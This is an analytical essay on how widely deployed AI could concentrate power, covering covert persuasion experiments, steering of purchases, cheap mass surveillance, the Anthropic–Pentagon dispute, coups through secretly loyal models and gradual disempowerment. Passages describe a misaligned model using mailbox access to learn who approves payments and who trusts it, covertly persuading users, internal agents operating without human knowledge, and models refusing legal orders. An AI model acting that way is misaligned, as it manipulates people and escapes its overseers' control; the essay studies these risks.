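None of these experiments tested the case that worries people most, in which someone has relied on the same assistant for years, told it about a divorce and an illness, and usually found its advice good. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most research on AI persuasion uses a single session, often with one fixed message. Velez and colleagues' participants had used their chatbot for only four weeks before the covert arguments began, and they knew they were in a study.

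Trust may affect how easily people are persuaded. Messages between friends can be unusually effective, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI, though more persuasive than strangers, may not be more persuasive than people the audience already trusts. It is unknown whether an assistant could become as trusted as a friend. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the covert effect was nearly three times as large among people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand as among those who hadn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

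Velez and colleagues gave their model instructions, but an operator could also train a model to persuade. In the 2025 British experiments, software that chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models, but less than one point to that of the leading commercial ones. It had learned from about 56,000 persuasive conversations in which the researchers had measured people's opinions. A large operator has far more conversations but rarely learns whether anyone changed their mind, though it could ask them or look for signs in their later chats.

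An operator whose personal agents choose internet providers for millions of households could also change what people buy without changing anyone's opinion. An experiment that measures only attitudes would not detect this.

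## What companies, governments or the system itself could do with this knowledge

An operator can use what it knows about people without persuading them of anything. It can help a seller set a price, choose which offer an agent accepts, or hand records to a government that wants to know who attended a meeting.

### The company

Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide, and the most that each enquiring traveller would pay is spread evenly between $100 and $200. If the hotel has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at $150. Half of the travellers book, the hotel makes an average profit of $25 per enquiry, and travellers gain an average of $12.50 per enquiry in value beyond what they pay. If the hotel knew each traveller's limit and charged exactly that, everyone would book, the hotel would make an average profit of $50 per enquiry, and travellers would gain nothing.

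Working out those limits from old conversations would be hard. Park and colleagues' simulations, for example, predicted choices about money no better than the average did. But users often tell a personal agent their limit directly, as when they ask for a room under $200. The operator could sell that information to hotels or take a commission for sending bookings to one chain. As an invented example, suppose agents handled $5,000 of a household's spending each year and steering added 2% to the bill. The household would lose $100 and probably not notice, while ten million such households would lose $1 billion in total.

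There seems to be no public case of an AI operator doing this. OpenAI openly sells advertisements and uses people's chats to choose some of them. Older platforms have gone further. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. The Commission also accused Amazon of using independent sellers' confidential data to plan its own retail business. Amazon promised in 2022 not to use the data that way, and the case ended without a finding that it had broken the law.

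The Amazon case is the closest precedent for an operator learning its rivals' plans from their staff. If a start-up's employees draft the launch of a legal assistant in their personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI holds a copy of the plan. OpenAI could also find product ideas without reading any such plan, because anonymous usage totals would show which new uses of ChatGPT were growing fastest and might be worth turning into products.

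The competition sceptics would say that customers can leave an operator that abuses their trust, but customers will do so only if they notice the abuse. In the American search experiment, many people kept using Bing even when its results were in reverse order. An overpriced hotel room is easier to detect than a mediocre search result, though, because anyone can ask another company's assistant to check the price. Journalists or regulators could run thousands of these checks.

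A company could also gain power over institutions that can't easily work without its system. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on access creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The institute was defending the US government against Anthropic, but its argument also applies to a hospital that runs its rotas and billing on one operator's agents.

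In February 2026, President Trump ordered all American government agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, which tested how much they depended on it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military, which had built Claude into more of its work, got up to six months. Agencies could evidently drop a chatbot quickly, though the court's order doesn't show how much their work suffered. The government had most of the power in this case. Anthropic says the government's actions cost it billions of dollars in business, and few hospitals could do that much damage to a supplier.

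### What it costs to read everything

Governments have long collected more data than their staff could read. In a brief supporting Anthropic, two civil liberties groups describe American agencies buying phone locations and web-browsing records from data brokers (ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026)). The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a 2021 memo that it had bought location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search that data. The brief argues for one side, but much of its account of these purchases relies on the agencies' own letters and memos.

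Most people whose records an agency held were fairly safe because no analyst had time to look at them. The ACLU and CDT argue that AI removes this protection. A model can match a nameless phone to a person, combine its movements with browsing records and social media posts, and do the same for everyone else in the database.

A rough estimate shows how much the cost has changed. If a person sends and receives 100 messages a day of 20 words each, that makes 730,000 words a year, or about a million tokens, and about a trillion tokens for a million people. The table assumes that the reader also writes a note of about 75 words on each person every day. The model prices are list prices from late 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $5 and $25.

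| Reader | Cost of one million people's messages for a year |
|---|---|
| Cheap model | about $115,000 |
| Leading model | about $5.9 million |
| Human analysts | about $2.7 billion |

The human figure assumes 27,000 analysts who read 250 words a minute for 1,800 hours a year and cost $100,000 each. It excludes the time they would need to write the notes. With the cheap model, covering all 340 million Americans would cost about $39 million a year. Models of a given quality have become cheaper since 2025, so the cost in late 2026 is probably lower. The National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting nearly 200 million text messages a day, according to 2014 press reports that ACLU and CDT cite. At the same message length, the cheap model could read a day's worth for about $540.

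These figures leave out the cost of getting the messages, storing them and acting on what the model finds. Suppose 100 people in the million are planning violence, and the model flags 90 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. Investigators would have a list of about 10,000 innocent people and 90 guilty ones. If each case takes a day, checking them all would take around 45 full-time staff for a year. Human time therefore still limits the government, but far less than before. A government that wants to frighten its critics might not care much about the false alarms.

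A government can do all of this without chatbot records by applying a purchased model's skills to data it already has. Wide deployment adds another source of data, because people tell an assistant about illnesses, debts and quarrels that they would not post online. Courts and police have already obtained some of those conversations.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. He warned that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the two bans.

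Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's refusal the day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's life on a huge scale. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

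The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the military "has no interest" in using AI for it. He added that no company would dictate the terms of the military's operational decisions (Ford (2026), in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*). Parnell and Amodei could both have been sincere if they meant different things by "surveillance". The law already forbids tapping phones without a warrant, but a contract for all lawful uses may well allow analysing location data that an agency has bought.

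On 27 February, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. OpenAI then announced its own deal with the Department of War. It allowed use for all lawful purposes, with some limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 2 March, the two sides added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance, including through purchased personal data, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

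That addition answers much of Amodei's objection, at least on paper. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* raises the question of what a ban on "deliberate" and "intentional" surveillance means for information about Americans that turns up incidentally in large datasets. For example, an analyst might ask a model to trace a foreign suspect's contacts through a database that also records a million Americans' movements.

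The two companies also differ in how far they can enforce their rules. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had it, so it had only the contract to enforce its ban. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud with its own safety software and says it can check independently that the Department respects its limits. This gives OpenAI a better chance of stopping abuse, but it also gives the company more power over its customer, the kind of power that worries the America First Policy Institute.

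Anthropic sued over the government's response and has won one case and lost another. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. Lin noted that the day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk, a senior Pentagon official had written "we are very close here" about a contract. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that overly constrained models might shut down during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it.

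The case is decent evidence that having several suppliers and independent courts can slow a government down. But competition also let the Pentagon replace a supplier that refused, although public attention to the dispute probably helped OpenAI get stricter terms a few days later.

### Fewer people who can refuse

A government that abuses its power usually needs many people to help, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to process arrests. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need. If AI systems did most of the work in an army and a civil service, a small group that controlled the systems could seize power without persuading thousands of people to join.

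Someone inside an AI company might train a model to be secretly loyal to one person. That loyalty would be of little use in a laboratory, but if the military, the police and several ministries all adopted the model, each would be relying on a system that served that person.

An army that used models from several companies, tested them independently and kept people in command would be much harder to capture. Davidson and colleagues recommend similar measures, including audits for secret loyalties and rules that stop AI systems from assisting a coup. But each safeguard has a drawback. For example, a model that can refuse an illegal order might also refuse a legal one by mistake, which is close to what the appeals court's majority feared.

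### The system itself

A widely used model can do a lot of damage without any aims of its own. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and any given system has a 1% chance of missing a particular dangerous combination of drugs. If each hospital uses an unrelated system, about ten will miss it. If they all use the same model, there is a 1% chance that all of them will miss it and a 99% chance that none will. The average number of hospitals that miss it is ten either way, but if the shared model misses it, there may be no hospital left to notice the mistake.

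Second opinions also become less useful when both come from the same model. Two independent checkers that each miss 5% of errors will both miss only 0.25%, but two copies of one model may miss the same 5%. An operator can repair every copy at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But someone has to notice the fault first, and OpenAI's own tests had not detected it.

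A more serious possibility is a misaligned model, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend. With access to mailboxes and calendars, it could learn who approves payments, who is overworked and who trusts it. But it could only draw on what a billion people have told other copies if it had access to the operator's logs, so strict permissions are a strong defence.

Agents that work inside AI companies are the most likely to have such access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small operation without humans knowing.

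Outsiders can examine AI operators when the companies give them access. METR, for example, was able to use the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to see information that the companies had not published. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists misalignment in high-stakes settings as one of three routes to catastrophe, according to the forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

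If Patel is right that deployment will eventually make models far more capable, a misaligned model could do more harm with the same access, so permissions that are strict enough today may become too loose.

### Power that nobody seizes

People could also lose power without anyone deciding to ignore them, and without a coup, a rogue model or even a greedy company. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, firms and governments have less reason to do what people want.

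Institutions depend on people partly for what they know. A head office consults its café managers because they know their neighbourhoods, and a ministry listens to teachers because they know what happens in classrooms. If AI agents already report this, the consultation may continue as a courtesy and then stop. The managers would then lose influence, even if every decision improved. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call risks like this systemic, meaning that they arise from how AI fits into society and no single actor intends them.

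Competition, which the sceptics rely on to restrain operators, makes this problem worse. A firm that keeps asking people when an AI would be faster and cheaper will lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the effects to spread between institutions. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, for example, governments would have more reason to please those companies and less to please voters.

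The main objection is that people would still own companies and elect governments. Pensioners contribute little labour, yet they do fairly well in most democracies because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on human workers, and that voting rights may be harder to defend once societies no longer do. Some oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because they need little tax from their citizens and give them little political power, though Norway is both rich in oil and very democratic. The incentive Kulveit and colleagues describe is real, but there is little evidence yet on how strong it would be against well-established laws.

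### Bargaining over data together

If operators need people's knowledge, people might demand something in return. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that people negotiate in groups. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever can collect and process it on a large scale. Vincent et al. say that, at the extreme, this could leave wealth and information with a handful of actors or even one.

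Under their proposal, journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users would appoint trusted organisations to bargain with AI companies. These organisations could negotiate payment, limits on how a company uses the data, and reports on that use. Governments would clarify that such groups do not break competition law, since producers who agree on a price can look a lot like a cartel. Researchers would develop better ways to estimate how much each source of data improves a model.

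The two sisters with pharmacy receipts show why bargaining together could help. When they sold separately, the operator paid $7.20 in total for privacy they valued at $20. Negotiating as a pair, they could refuse anything below $20. The data was worth only $16 to the operator, so there would be no sale, and the three of them would be better off in total.

Collective bargaining would be harder with a billion users. Allcott and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that Bing's click-through rate would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points if it lost half its data. A strike by half of an operator's users might do similarly little harm to its model, which would leave a users' union with little bargaining power. The evidence that rivals can manage without the leader's data also implies that the leader can manage without many of its users. Groups with rare knowledge, such as specialist nurses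 or aircraft mechanics, would be in a stronger position, and so would publishers whose new articles the operator needs every day.

Vincent and colleagues consider regulation and open models as alternatives to a bargaining group. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have political influence and countries struggle to coordinate. They also argue that open models may not spread power widely if the best closed models stay ahead or if only wealthy firms can afford to use the open ones well. These criticisms are fair, but a bargaining group faces some of the same opponents and would need new rules before it could do much.

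A contract between users and an operator also can't stop a court order or prevent a government from buying the same facts elsewhere. An organisation that held ten million members' records in order to bargain over them would become a target for thieves and investigators. Vincent and colleagues suggest federated data management tools, which could let members keep their records while the organisation negotiates how others may use them.
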